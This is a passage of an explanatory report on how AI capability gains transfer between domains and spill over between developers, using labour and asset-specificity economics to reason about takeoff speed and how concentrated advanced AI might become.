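# Whether AI capability transfers across projects, and what that implies for takeoff

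## Two ways a gain in AI capability can spread

An artificial intelligence (AI) model that improves at one kind of work may also improve at others. The advance may also help rival organisations build better models. How far gains spread in each way affects how quickly AI could surpass human ability in most kinds of work, and how many organisations would have the most capable systems if it did.

For example, the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding first among the areas of improvement. One measure of the gain is FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026 to grade AI-written code on whether a software project's maintainer would merge it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to its product page,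 *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Anthropic's customers benefit directly, because they can rent the better model for less money than the old one. It is less clear whether the gain spreads further. The work that made Fable 5.2 better at software may also have made it better at law, or at controlling a robot. It may also let OpenAI or Google build a better coding model than they could have built if Anthropic had never done that work.

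The published scores are not enough to answer either question. On a simulated robotics test, the new model scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. On one test of office work, the score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Anthropic does not attribute any of these gains to particular training. The robotics score may have risen because better coding helps a model control robots, because Anthropic trained the model on robotics directly, or because it improved the general training that all the model's skills depend on. The cause of a rival's gain is uncertain too. If OpenAI's next model writes better code, its engineers may have learned from Anthropic or found the same improvement on their own.

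### Transfer and spillover

A *developer* is an organisation that trains its own AI models, and a *domain* is a kind of work in which one can test skill separately, such as coding, law or robot control. *Transfer* occurs when training or progress in one domain changes a model's ability in another. It can be positive, zero or negative; for example, heavy training on code could make a model worse at something else. *Spillover* occurs when work at one developer improves another developer's models. Discussions of AI often conflate the two by asking whether capability carries over between "projects", meaning bodies of development work with a particular aim and owner. A gain that carried over from Anthropic's coding project to its robotics project would be transfer, while one that carried over from Anthropic's coding project to OpenAI's would be spillover.

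Transfer and spillover have largely different causes. Transfer depends on how models learn, and it would matter just as much if the world had only one developer. Spillover, which would matter even if every model could do only one thing, depends on what researchers publish, where they move for work, and what outsiders can learn from a finished model, for example by *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another).

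Developers also try to limit spillover by keeping secrets. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated purpose was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of the company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He granted that they would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Both episodes show that developers expect rivals to gain from what they learn, though not how much rivals would gain.

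Transfer can be wide or narrow whether spillover is large or small, so there are four combinations. Each suggests a different *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

| | Little spillover between developers | Much spillover between developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide transfer between domains** | Fast and concentrated: one developer pulls ahead in almost everything | Fast and shared: many developers advance together |
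| **Narrow transfer between domains** | Gradual, with a different leader in each domain | Gradual, with many specialists using common methods |

The rows differ in how fast AI progresses. If transfer is wide, a developer that improves its model at coding also improves it in many other domains without extra work. One of those domains may be AI research, in which case the better model helps to produce the next one. If transfer is narrow, each domain needs its own data, training and experts, so progress is piecemeal. The columns differ in who shares that progress. A developer keeps its lead if its methods stay secret, but others soon catch up if the methods leak.

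Real cases will fall between these extremes, and the columns are not fully independent of the rows. Suppose that rivals always take six months to reproduce a new method. That delay never puts the originator far ahead when progress is slow, but it could amount to a very large lead when progress is fast. Even reliable spillover might then leave capability in few hands for as long as the fast progress lasted. Later sections test these predictions against experiments on models and the record of competition between developers.

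### How developers make a model

How far a gain is likely to spread depends partly on which stage of a model's development it comes from. Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so the network learns useful patterns that no programmer wrote down. Anyone with a copy of the weights and computers able to run them has the model.

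Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, developers run a large and varied body of material through the network, up to trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers track progress by the *pretraining loss*, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in text the model has not seen before, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss falls as the predictions improve. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity as *e* raised to the power of the loss, when the loss uses the natural logarithm. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

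The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained for a particular job. *Post-training* prepares it for use. One method is *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will assist with scans. Another is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned the reward. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. Automatic checks work best where answers are clearly right or wrong, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. No comparable check exists for a closing speech to a jury, which is one reason developers can train models for coding more easily than for much of a lawyer's work.

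Leading developers differ somewhat in how they describe what each training stage contributes. Pachocki says that the many techniques developers apply to particular capabilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the later stage a more substantial role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not measure its effect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

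This matters for transfer because the two stages seem to differ in how broadly they improve a model. Pretraining covers almost everything that people write about, so a better base model is unlikely to improve in only one domain. Reinforcement learning targets chosen tasks. It may teach habits that are useful anywhere, such as checking one's work, or tricks that help only with the tasks in the training set. A single overall score, like the ones for GPT-4o and o3, cannot distinguish these cases.

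Every stage uses *compute*, which means both the computing power of chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that assembling the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models also use compute when they answer, and *reasoning models* use a lot because they write out intermediate steps first.

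Developers get more from the same chips as their methods improve, so researchers often speak of *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the training method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of work by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year. At that rate, a developer that repeated a training run of the same size two years later, with up-to-date methods, would have 36 times the effective compute. Better methods spread between developers more easily than chips do, because a rival that learns of a method can use it the next day while the inventor continues to use it, whereas a chip busy with one developer's training run is unavailable to others.

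### What a benchmark score measures

Evidence about both kinds of spread comes largely from *benchmarks* such as FrontierCode, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can use them to compare a model with its predecessor or with a competitor's product. They can also measure transfer by training a model in one domain and checking whether its score changes in another.

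That procedure can mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's estimate, calls even the best benchmarks "narrow glimpses" of what AI can do, and notes that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0%. Likewise, two strong models can both get nearly everything right. A model's ability in law could therefore improve a good deal after training on code without changing its score on a law test that was far too hard or far too easy. Contamination produces the opposite error. If a test's questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data, the score rises although the skill has not, and an observer may mistake memorization for transfer.

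Scores also depend on how much compute the tester allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that none of them completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have missed the capability. This especially affects comparisons between developers, since each company tends to choose the settings for its own published results.

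The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance on pre-release tests and usefulness in real settings, where tasks are longer and less tidy. So even if a benchmark score is sound and shows transfer, the model may be of little help to someone who works in the field.

### Takeoff of capability and takeoff of impact

Writers on takeoff disagree partly because they measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Others care more about where takeoff happens. In a *local takeoff*, one developer or system pulls far ahead of all the rest. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about that prospect. A takeoff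 can also be very fast without being local, as in the upper right corner of the table.

AI's capability and its effects can also grow at different speeds. Tom Davidson, who studied the subject for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Capabilities takeoff runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily perform all of them. Impact takeoff concerns the share of tasks that AI actually performs.

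Davidson guessed that capability would take about three years to cover this range. Actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI systems reliably did what people intended. New technologies such as computers have typically taken decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations that stand to be displaced will resist, and people may hesitate to hand over decisions even to a system with a good record. Other factors could shorten the transition. A developer might keep its best AI in-house to speed up its own research and release it only later, which would make the economic effects late and sudden, and a very capable AI might help its owners get past regulatory barriers. Davidson expected little lag within AI research, because regulation matters less there and developers have strong reasons to use what they build.

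These are one analyst's guesses, and Davidson calls the underlying probabilities "not robust". They also date from when AI's economic impact was less than $100 billion a year. The distinction is likely to stay useful for longer than the figures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but the economy could still change quickly or hardly change for years. Transfer between domains affects capability first. If transfer is broad, a model could learn to do accountancy, logistics and drug design within months of one another, but each industry would still have to reorganise itself before the economic effects were large.

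### Why economics is a useful source

Economists have asked for about sixty years whether skills and equipment keep their value when they move. Fluent Spanish is useful to a nurse, a lawyer and a hotel manager, and at any hospital, firm or hotel that hires them. Knowing the quirks of one company's filing system is useful only at that company. Equipment varies in the same way. A lorry can carry another owner's goods, but a pipeline from one oil well to one refinery is worth little to anyone else.

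The parallel with AI is close because economists ask both whether a skill helps in a different occupation, which corresponds to transfer, and whether it helps at a different employer, which is closer to spillover. They have also worked out how the answers affect behaviour, such as who will pay to create a skill and who will collect the return on it, which is useful for discussing whether AI developers can keep a lead. The parallel is limited because a worker who leaves takes the skill along and can be in only one place, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Much of the economic reasoning starts from Gary Becker's 1960s distinction between training that raises a worker's productivity at many firms and training that raises it only at the firm that provides it.

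## General and specific human capital

Economists use the term *human capital* for the knowledge and skill that make people more productive. Much of it comes from training at work, and economists long worried that firms would provide too little training. Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that a firm has a weak incentive to train people who can leave for a competitor that needs the same skills. Gary Becker reached a different conclusion in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) by asking who bears the cost of training, and he developed the theory further in the book *Human Capital* (1964).

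Becker calls training *general* if it is useful at many firms besides the one that provides it. A doctor who trains at one hospital can use the skills at others. Training is *specific* if it raises productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, such as learning how a particular company is organised or, in the armed forces, learning to fly a fighter plane. Perfectly general training raises productivity equally everywhere, and completely specific training has no value at any other firm. Most training falls between these extremes, and Becker treats it as the sum of a general part and a specific part.

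In Becker's sense, a skill is general if many employers can use it, even if it applies to only one kind of work. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) gives the example of knowing how to use a printing machine. The skill is of little use outside the printing industry, but it is general because many printing firms have similar machines. Conversely, someone who knows one company very well might use that knowledge in sales, purchasing and personnel, but find it useless at a competitor.

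### Who pays for training

Becker's main result assumes a competitive labour market, where firms bid for workers until each worker's wage equals the value of what that worker adds to output. Suppose a firm trains someone in an initial period. It breaks even when

*MP*₀ + *G* = *W*₀ + *C*

*MP*₀ is what the trainee could have produced by working full time instead of learning, *W*₀ is the trainee's wage, and *C* is the full cost of training, including the lost output. *G* is the firm's return, the total present value of the worker's output minus wages in all later periods.

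If the training is perfectly general, the trained worker is worth as much to competitors as to the firm that did the training. Competition therefore pushes the later wage up to the worker's full output, and *G* is zero. The equation reduces to *W*₀ = *MP*₀ − *C*, so the trainee pays for the training by accepting a lower wage.

For example, suppose a job lasts two years and there is no interest. An untrained worker produces $30,000 a year. Training in the first year costs $10,000 and raises output in the second year to $40,000. If the training is general, the worker earns $20,000 in the first year and $40,000 in the second. If the firm paid for the training and tried to recover the money by paying only $35,000 in the second year, a competitor could offer $36,000 and still make a profit. Competitive firms will therefore provide general training, but workers will pay for it through lower wages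 while they train.

The US armed forces ignored this logic by paying for much of their recruits' training without matching civilian wages afterwards. Re-enlistment rates were lower where the military had taught more civilian skills, and Becker reports that well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

With completely specific training, the same worker would produce $40,000 at the firm but could still earn only $30,000 elsewhere. If the firm paid the whole cost and kept the whole gain, the worker would lose nothing by quitting, and the firm would lose its investment. If the worker paid the whole cost, a dismissal would destroy the worker's investment. They can reduce both risks by sharing the cost and the return. If the firm takes 60% of each, the worker earns $26,000 in the first year and $34,000 in the second. The second-year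 wage is $4,000 more than other employers would offer, and the firm gains $6,000 from keeping the worker, so both have a reason to continue the employment.

If the firm collects a fraction *a* of the return, the training wage is *MP*₀ − (1 − *a*)*C*. The right value of *a* depends on how strongly wages affect quitting and profits affect layoffs. The more specific the training, the larger the share of its cost the firm should bear. Specificity depends on the market as well as the skill. If a firm faced almost no competition for workers, nearly all of its training would be specific in practice, because its staff would have nowhere else to use it.

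### Why firms pay for some general training

Firms often pay for training that looks general. Acemoglu and Pischke's main example is the German apprenticeship system, in which firms follow a prescribed curriculum and apprentices take an external exam. Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training surveyed the costs in 1991. An average apprentice cost the firm DM 29,573 a year and produced work worth DM 11,711, leaving a net cost of DM 17,862.

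That estimate falls to DM 6,340 if one leaves out the cost of part-time trainers, whom the firm might have employed anyway. If one also assumes that apprentices' work was worth twice as much as the survey supposed, the average firm made a profit on them. However, firms with at least 500 employees still lost DM 7,575 per apprentice on those assumptions, so large firms, at least, seem to have paid for general skills. American temporary-help agencies also paid to teach computer and typing skills to people who had no obligation to work for them afterwards, although the trainees were not paid for their time.

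Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. Let *f*(*τ*) be a worker's output after an amount of training *τ*, *w*(*τ*) the wage that the firm must pay, and *c*(*τ*) the cost of the training. The firm earns *f*(*τ*) − *w*(*τ*) from the worker, so if it bears the whole cost, it will train up to the point where

*c*′(*τ*) = *f*′(*τ*) − *w*′(*τ*)

The left side is the cost of a little more training, and the right side is how much that training widens the gap between output and pay. Firms invest in training when it raises output more than wages, which is called *wage compression*. If training raises output by $10,000 and the wage by $6,000, the firm gains $4,000 and may pay for at least part of the course. If every worker earned $5,000 less than they produced, regardless of training, the firm would profit from each of them but gain nothing by training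 them.

Wages might be compressed for several reasons. Looking for another job takes time and money, so a worker may accept only part of the gain from training. A minimum wage can have a similar effect, because a firm that trains someone whose output is below the minimum need not raise that person's pay. Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that in such cases, technically general skills become specific in practice. *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* agrees that compression makes firms more willing to pay for general training but argues that they may pay for it even without compression.

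Another reason is that employers know more about their own workers than outsiders do. In *Why Do Firms Train?*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1996) propose that a firm learns how able its young workers are, while outsiders cannot tell whether someone left voluntarily or was fired for poor work. Outsiders therefore make low offers to everyone who leaves, so the firm can keep able workers while paying them less than the value of what they produce.

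Acemoglu and Pischke tested this idea on German apprentices who left their firms for military service. Conscription screened somewhat for physical fitness but was otherwise close to random, so leaving for the army was not a sign of low ability. These apprentices later earned more than those who had quit or been laid off. They also earned about as much as apprentices who stayed, or more, even though measures of ability suggested that the conscripts were somewhat less able. This is hard to explain if the training was mainly firm-specific, because the conscripts would have lost its value when they left. It fits the view that their skills were general and that the original employers had been underpaying the workers they kept.

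### Lazear's skill weights

Another difficulty for Becker's theory is that convincing examples of specific skills are rare. Workers do learn whom to ask for help and how to use a company's unusual equipment, but that seems minor compared with what they learn about their trade. Yet many studies found that an extra year with the same employer raised wages almost as much as an extra year of work in general. *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, 2003) offers an explanation that doesn't require any skill to be unique to a firm.

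Lazear describes a small Silicon Valley company that made software for reducing tax bills. Its managers needed to know tax law, economics and programming. Many other firms used each of these skills, but few, if any, needed all of them in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably find a job that used only some of them. The published version, Lazear (2009), has a similar example in which only one firm may want workers trained in programming, economics and accounting.

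The model has two skills, *A* and *B*. A worker's earnings at firm *i* are

*y* = *λᵢA* + (1 − *λᵢ*)*B*

where *λᵢ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on skill *A*. Workers choose how much of each skill to learn before they know whether they will stay. They set the cost of learning a little more of a skill equal to what it is likely to earn, taking into account both the current firm and the firms where they might end up. Someone who expects to stay will mainly learn what the current firm wants.

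Suppose a tax firm puts a weight of 0.8 on tax law and 0.2 on programming, while a software company reverses the weights. Earnings are in thousands of dollars, and learning *A* units of tax law and *B* units of programming costs (*A*² + *B*²)/200 in the same units. The best amount of each skill is then 100 times its expected weight. A worker at the tax firm with a 90% chance of staying expects a weight on tax law of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so they learn 74 units of tax law and 26 of programming. A worker with an even chance of moving learns 50 of each.

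| Chance of staying | Tax law | Programming | Earnings at the tax firm | Earnings at the software firm | Loss from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74 | 26 | 64.4 | 35.6 | 28.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The loss from moving equals (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)(*A* − *B*), or 0.6 × 48 = 28.8 for the specialist. It depends on how much the firms differ and how lopsided the worker's skills are. The specialist earns more by staying but risks losing almost half of that income, even though both firms use both skills. A worker facing that risk will not want to pay the full cost of training. Lazear's model can therefore explain why an employer might pay for a programming course that seems entirely general.

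The loss also depends on which other employers are hiring. If a third firm put a weight of 0.7 on tax law, the specialist could earn 59.6 there and would lose only 4.8. The same skills are therefore less specific in a city with many employers than in a town with two. Becker's standard examples do not lead to this prediction, because knowing one company's filing system is no more useful when there are many other companies. Lazear also predicted larger losses for workers who leave firms in new and unusual industries.

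In simulations, Lazear's model roughly reproduced the wage patterns that motivated it, but only under strong assumptions. When firms' skill weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and workers had a 90% chance of staying, the wage effect of time with one employer was 30% as large as that of general experience. The ratio reached about 90% only when every firm used just one of the two skills. The model makes it plausible that human capital can be firm-specific even when no single skill is unique to a firm, but how much of it is firm-specific is an empirical question.

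### Measuring how specific skills are

Economists usually estimate how specific skills are by comparing people's wages before and after they change jobs. *Displaced workers*, who lose their jobs for reasons such as a plant closure, are particularly useful to study because they did not choose to leave. They should soon earn as much as before if their skills were general, while the size of any lasting wage loss should show what their skills were specific to.

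Derek Neal's *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (1995) used the US Displaced Worker Surveys to compare displaced workers who found new jobs in their old industry with those who changed industry. Those who changed tended to lose more in wages, and the extra loss was larger for workers with more experience and longer service in the old job. This suggests that some skill that looked firm-specific was useful throughout an industry.

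Parent (2000), in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, reached a similar conclusion from two surveys that followed Americans over several years. An earlier analysis had estimated that ten years with the same employer raised wages by about 25%. That effect almost disappeared once Parent accounted for total experience in the industry, although the result varied somewhat between occupations.

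Later research suggested that human capital is tied more to occupation than to employer or industry. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12% to 20% higher, other things being equal. After accounting for this, time with an employer or in an industry added relatively little. An accountant who moves from a bank to a hospital should therefore keep most of the wage premium, while one who moves to the bank's marketing department may not. These estimates depend on accurate job records, since a clerical error can look like a change of occupation. An earlier version of the study, by Manovskii and Kambourov (2004), used newly recoded records from a long-running US household survey and put the gain from ten years in an occupation at 19% or more.

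Occupational labels are still crude, because some occupations are much more alike than others. *Human Capital Specificity* (Poletaev and Robinson, 2008) used a US government directory of jobs to describe each job by four basic skills. Displaced workers' wage losses were more closely related to changes in this mix of skills than to changes of industry or occupation. The moves that lowered wages were largely to jobs that demanded much less skill.

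Another approach is to describe each occupation by the tasks that people in it perform and to calculate how far apart two occupations are. A common measure treats each occupation's task weights as an arrow and compares the directions of the arrows:

similarity = Σ *xⱼyⱼ* / √(Σ *xⱼ*² × Σ *yⱼ*²)

where *xⱼ* and *yⱼ* are the weights that the two occupations give to task *j*. The distance is 1 minus the similarity. In the earlier example, the tax firm's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are at a distance of 0.53 from the software company's, but only about 0.01 from those of the third firm.

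Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, combined task data of this kind with German records of people's careers. They found that workers usually moved to occupations with similar tasks, and that the similarity increased with experience. Skills also proved more portable than economists had thought. *Task-specific capital*, which is skill at particular tasks, usable in any occupation that involves them, accounted for up to 52% of wage growth. In the first circulated version (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2007), the share over ten years was at least 40% for university graduates, 35% for low-skilled workers and 25% for those in between. The difference between the versions is a reason to treat the exact share with caution.

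Task distance is the same in both directions, which is a limitation because transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. A surgeon may find a hospital clerk's paperwork easy, but the clerk cannot perform surgery. In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2025), Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues infer that one skill builds on another if nearly all occupations that require the first also require the second, but many that require the second do not require the first. Specialised skills that build on broad foundations in this way tended to take longer to learn and to carry higher wages. The method relies on which skills appear together in jobs, so it cannot prove that learning one makes the other easier to learn.

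General and specific skills may also increase each other's value. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that knowing a software package is worth more to someone who also understands the goals of their division. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) finds that this gives an employer that can offer specific training a reason to pay for general training too. Dividing a worker's ability into a general part and a specific part, as Becker did, may therefore miss value that comes from the combination.

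All the wage studies share a selection problem because people do not end up in their new jobs at random. Displaced workers do not choose to lose their jobs, but they have some choice over what they do next. If the most able are also the most likely to find work in their old field, the others' larger losses will partly reflect lower ability, and researchers will overestimate how specific human capital is. The bias can also go the other way, because some people may change occupation only when they get an unusually good offer, and their losses will be smaller than a typical worker's would be. Length of service is not random either, since people tend to stay in jobs that suit them and pay well.

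Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) used US surveys of displaced workers from 2004 to 2010 and found that earnings losses varied with the similarity between the old occupation and the new one. However, people who had earned more before losing their jobs also tended to find more similar work, so similarity partly reflected differences between the workers themselves. One remedy is to replace the distance between each person's old and new occupations with the distance that other people leaving the same occupation typically move. This removes some of the effect of individual choice, but it does not help if people in certain occupations differ in ways that also affect their wages.

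Skills seem to lose value mainly when the content of the work changes, and much less when only the employer changes. The studies agree more on this pattern than on the size of the effects.

### Comparing a worker's skills with a model's

Two of these ideas apply readily to AI. The first is that value depends on a mix of skills. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at law may be nearly useless for a job that needs both, even if many customers want each skill separately. The second is that skill should carry over more easily between similar tasks. The distances between tasks would need to be measured again for AI, because tasks that are close for people may not be close for a model. For example, a care assistant both talks to patients and lifts them out of bed, but a language model might learn the first task from text and make no progress on the second.

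Researchers can also avoid the selection problem more easily with models than with people. Economists cannot give the same person two different careers, but researchers can train one copy of a model on law and another on code, then compare the two on the same tests.

Much of the rest of the theory assumes that a worker can be in only one place at a time, but copies of an AI model can work in several places at once. In the two-firm example, suppose an AI model has the same learning costs as the worker and one copy works at each firm. The developer earns 0.8*A* + 0.2*B* from the tax firm and 0.2*A* + 0.8*B* from the software company, or *A* + *B* in total. The best choice is now 100 units of each skill, compared with 74 and 26 for the specialist worker. Each copy earns 100, and neither would lose anything by moving to the other firm. More copies would justify still more training, because the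 developer pays for training once and earns a return on every copy.

This calculation assumes that learning one skill does not interfere with the other, and it ignores the cost of running a larger model. If the interference is severe or the running cost is high, a developer may prefer several specialised models to one general model. But people usually specialise because one career is too short to learn and use everything, and that reason is much weaker for a model.

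A model also cannot quit or ask for higher pay. In Becker's account, workers collect the return on their general skills because nobody can use those skills without their permission. A model's skills are in its weights, which the developer controls, so the developer can profit from general training that a competitive employer would not pay for. The developer has less control over its training methods, because they can leak and the researchers who know them can take jobs elsewhere. Becker contrasted workers' skills with inventions that a firm can neither patent nor keep secret, which any competitor may use. A leaked training method is like such an invention.

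The kind of hidden information that Acemoglu and Pischke studied matters less for a model that anyone can rent. An outside employer has to guess how able a job applicant is, whereas a customer can try the model on its own work before paying for much use. The customer may still have to give the model firm-specific knowledge, such as where its files are and which exceptions its staff make to the written rules, but once it has written this down, every copy it uses can read it.

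## Asset specificity and what AI developers own

Besides skills, firms own machines, buildings, data and software, and these can also lose value in other hands. *Asset specificity* is the share of an asset's value that disappears when it goes to its next best use:

specificity = 1 − (value in next best use ÷ value in current use)

Oliver Williamson made asset specificity central to the study of firms in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) and distinguished several sources of it. An asset may be stuck in one place, designed for one purpose, or built for one large, irreplaceable customer. It may also be knowledge that people gained by doing a particular job.

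### The hold-up problem

Specific assets expose their owners to renegotiation. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press whose owner installs it for a newspaper publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day. Moving the press to another area would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day.

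The owner can refuse any offer below $5,500 before buying the press, but once it is installed, the owner bears its $4,000 daily cost whatever happens. If the publisher then claims it can pay only $3,600, the owner would have $2,100 left after running costs, compared with $2,000 from the second publisher and $1,000 from moving the press. The owner's best option is to accept, even though that means losing $1,900 a day on the investment. This is the *hold-up problem*. The specificity of the press in this example is 50%, because its daily earnings after running costs would fall from $4,000 to $2,000 in the next best use. Without the second publisher, it would be 75%.

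The owner can threaten the publisher too. A newspaper has to come out tomorrow, so an owner who reports a sudden breakdown may be able to extract more than $5,500. Both sides can anticipate this, and they may respond by investing less or by paying for standby equipment they would not otherwise need.

A long-term contract helps, but nobody can write down every contingency, and a lawsuit may take years. The prospect of future business also discourages cheating, as long as it is worth more than the gain from cheating once. The remaining solution is for the publisher to own the press. Running a bigger firm adds costs, but Klein and colleagues assume that these do not rise with specificity, whereas the cost of relying on contracts does. Firms should therefore tend to own their most specific assets and rent the others. In 1978, newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, but book publishers,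 who could wait longer and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally did not.

Their best-known case is General Motors, which signed a ten-year contract in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either side expected. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. The two firms merged in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up at all, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

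A company that builds a data centre for a single AI developer is in much the same position as the press owner, and a developer halfway through a training run is as exposed as the newspaper. Both have reason to sign long contracts or to combine under one owner, which helps determine how large AI firms become.

### What used assets sell for

Researchers can estimate specificity from the resale price of equipment when a business closes. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down or wound down after the Cold War. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots for $18.7 million. For 127 of the more valuable items, all from one plant, they also knew the original price. After adjusting it for inflation and ordinary ageing, they found that the equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

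More specialised equipment lost a larger share of its value. The discount was 42% for forklifts, 63% for machine tools and 84% for profilers, huge machines that cut pieces of wing and fuselage. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable items, or 29% more after allowing for whether the plant sold them privately or at auction. Buyers from outside the industry had little use for some of the features that had made the equipment expensive. For example, one company bought an aerospace wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour and rented it to bicycle helmet designers and architects, most of whom needed much slower winds.

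Specificity explains only part of the average loss of 72 cents on the dollar. The whole industry was shrinking, so the buyers who would normally have valued the equipment most had little need for it. Haste also contributed to the loss. One plant belonged to a heavily indebted firm and went straight to auction. Another belonged to a firm with plenty of cash, which spent four months negotiating private sales before it held an auction. Two thirds of those private sales, by value, went to aerospace firms, compared with 10% of sales at the public auctions.

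At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino made a similar estimate for 391 used airliners sold while air travel was growing. He found that they sold at almost no discount beyond what their age explained. Airliners are useful only for flying, but one airline can use them about as well as another. An asset can therefore be highly specific to a use without being specific to its owner.

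*Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2023) covers many more industries. US companies that reorganise under Chapter 11 bankruptcy must estimate what their assets would bring in if they closed instead, and they usually hire specialist appraisers. Kermani and Ma collected these estimates from about 400 cases filed between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would bring in 35% of their book value, which is cost minus depreciation. The figure was 62% for transport services but only 4% for car dealers, although the dealers could expect to recover 88% on their stock of cars.

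Assets resold for a smaller share of their cost if they were hard to move, made to order or quick to wear out. These three characteristics accounted for nearly 40% of the variation between industries. Durability matters because selling takes time, and a short-lived asset loses much of its value before it reaches a buyer. The figures are appraisals, though they agree well with auction results where both exist. Because the rates compare resale value with cost, they understate the loss from moving assets when a firm's assets are worth more to it than they cost, as is often the case for profitable firms.

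The estimates most relevant to AI developers are those for intangible assets such as software, patents and customer data. Kermani and Ma put the average recovery at 25% of book value and concluded that such assets are not necessarily more specific than physical ones. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, found that these estimates counted the proceeds from selling intangible assets that firms had created themselves but not the cost of making them, because accounting rules mostly leave such assets out of book value. For American Airlines' parent company, this produced a recovery rate of 421%. After Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of the missing costs, that rate fell to 89% and the average across industries fell to less than 3%.

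The correction relies on rules of thumb, such as counting all research spending and 30% of selling and administrative spending as investment. Some of that money went to failed projects, which are worth little to their owners or anyone else. The true average is therefore uncertain, but 25% looks much too high. American Airlines did far better than average because its intangible assets included take-off and landing slots, which any airline could use.

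### What a rival would pay

If an AI developer closed and sold everything it had, what a rival would pay for each asset would depend on whether the asset is useful in other domains and whether it is useful to other owners. Few of these assets have a public resale market, so most of the ratings below are inferences from each asset's characteristics.

| Asset | Specific to a domain? | Specific to its owner? |
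|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Slightly |
| Data centres | No | Slightly, but fixed to a site |
| Datasets | Often | Only where law or licences restrict transfer |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Strongly | Slightly |
| Training code | Slightly | Partly |
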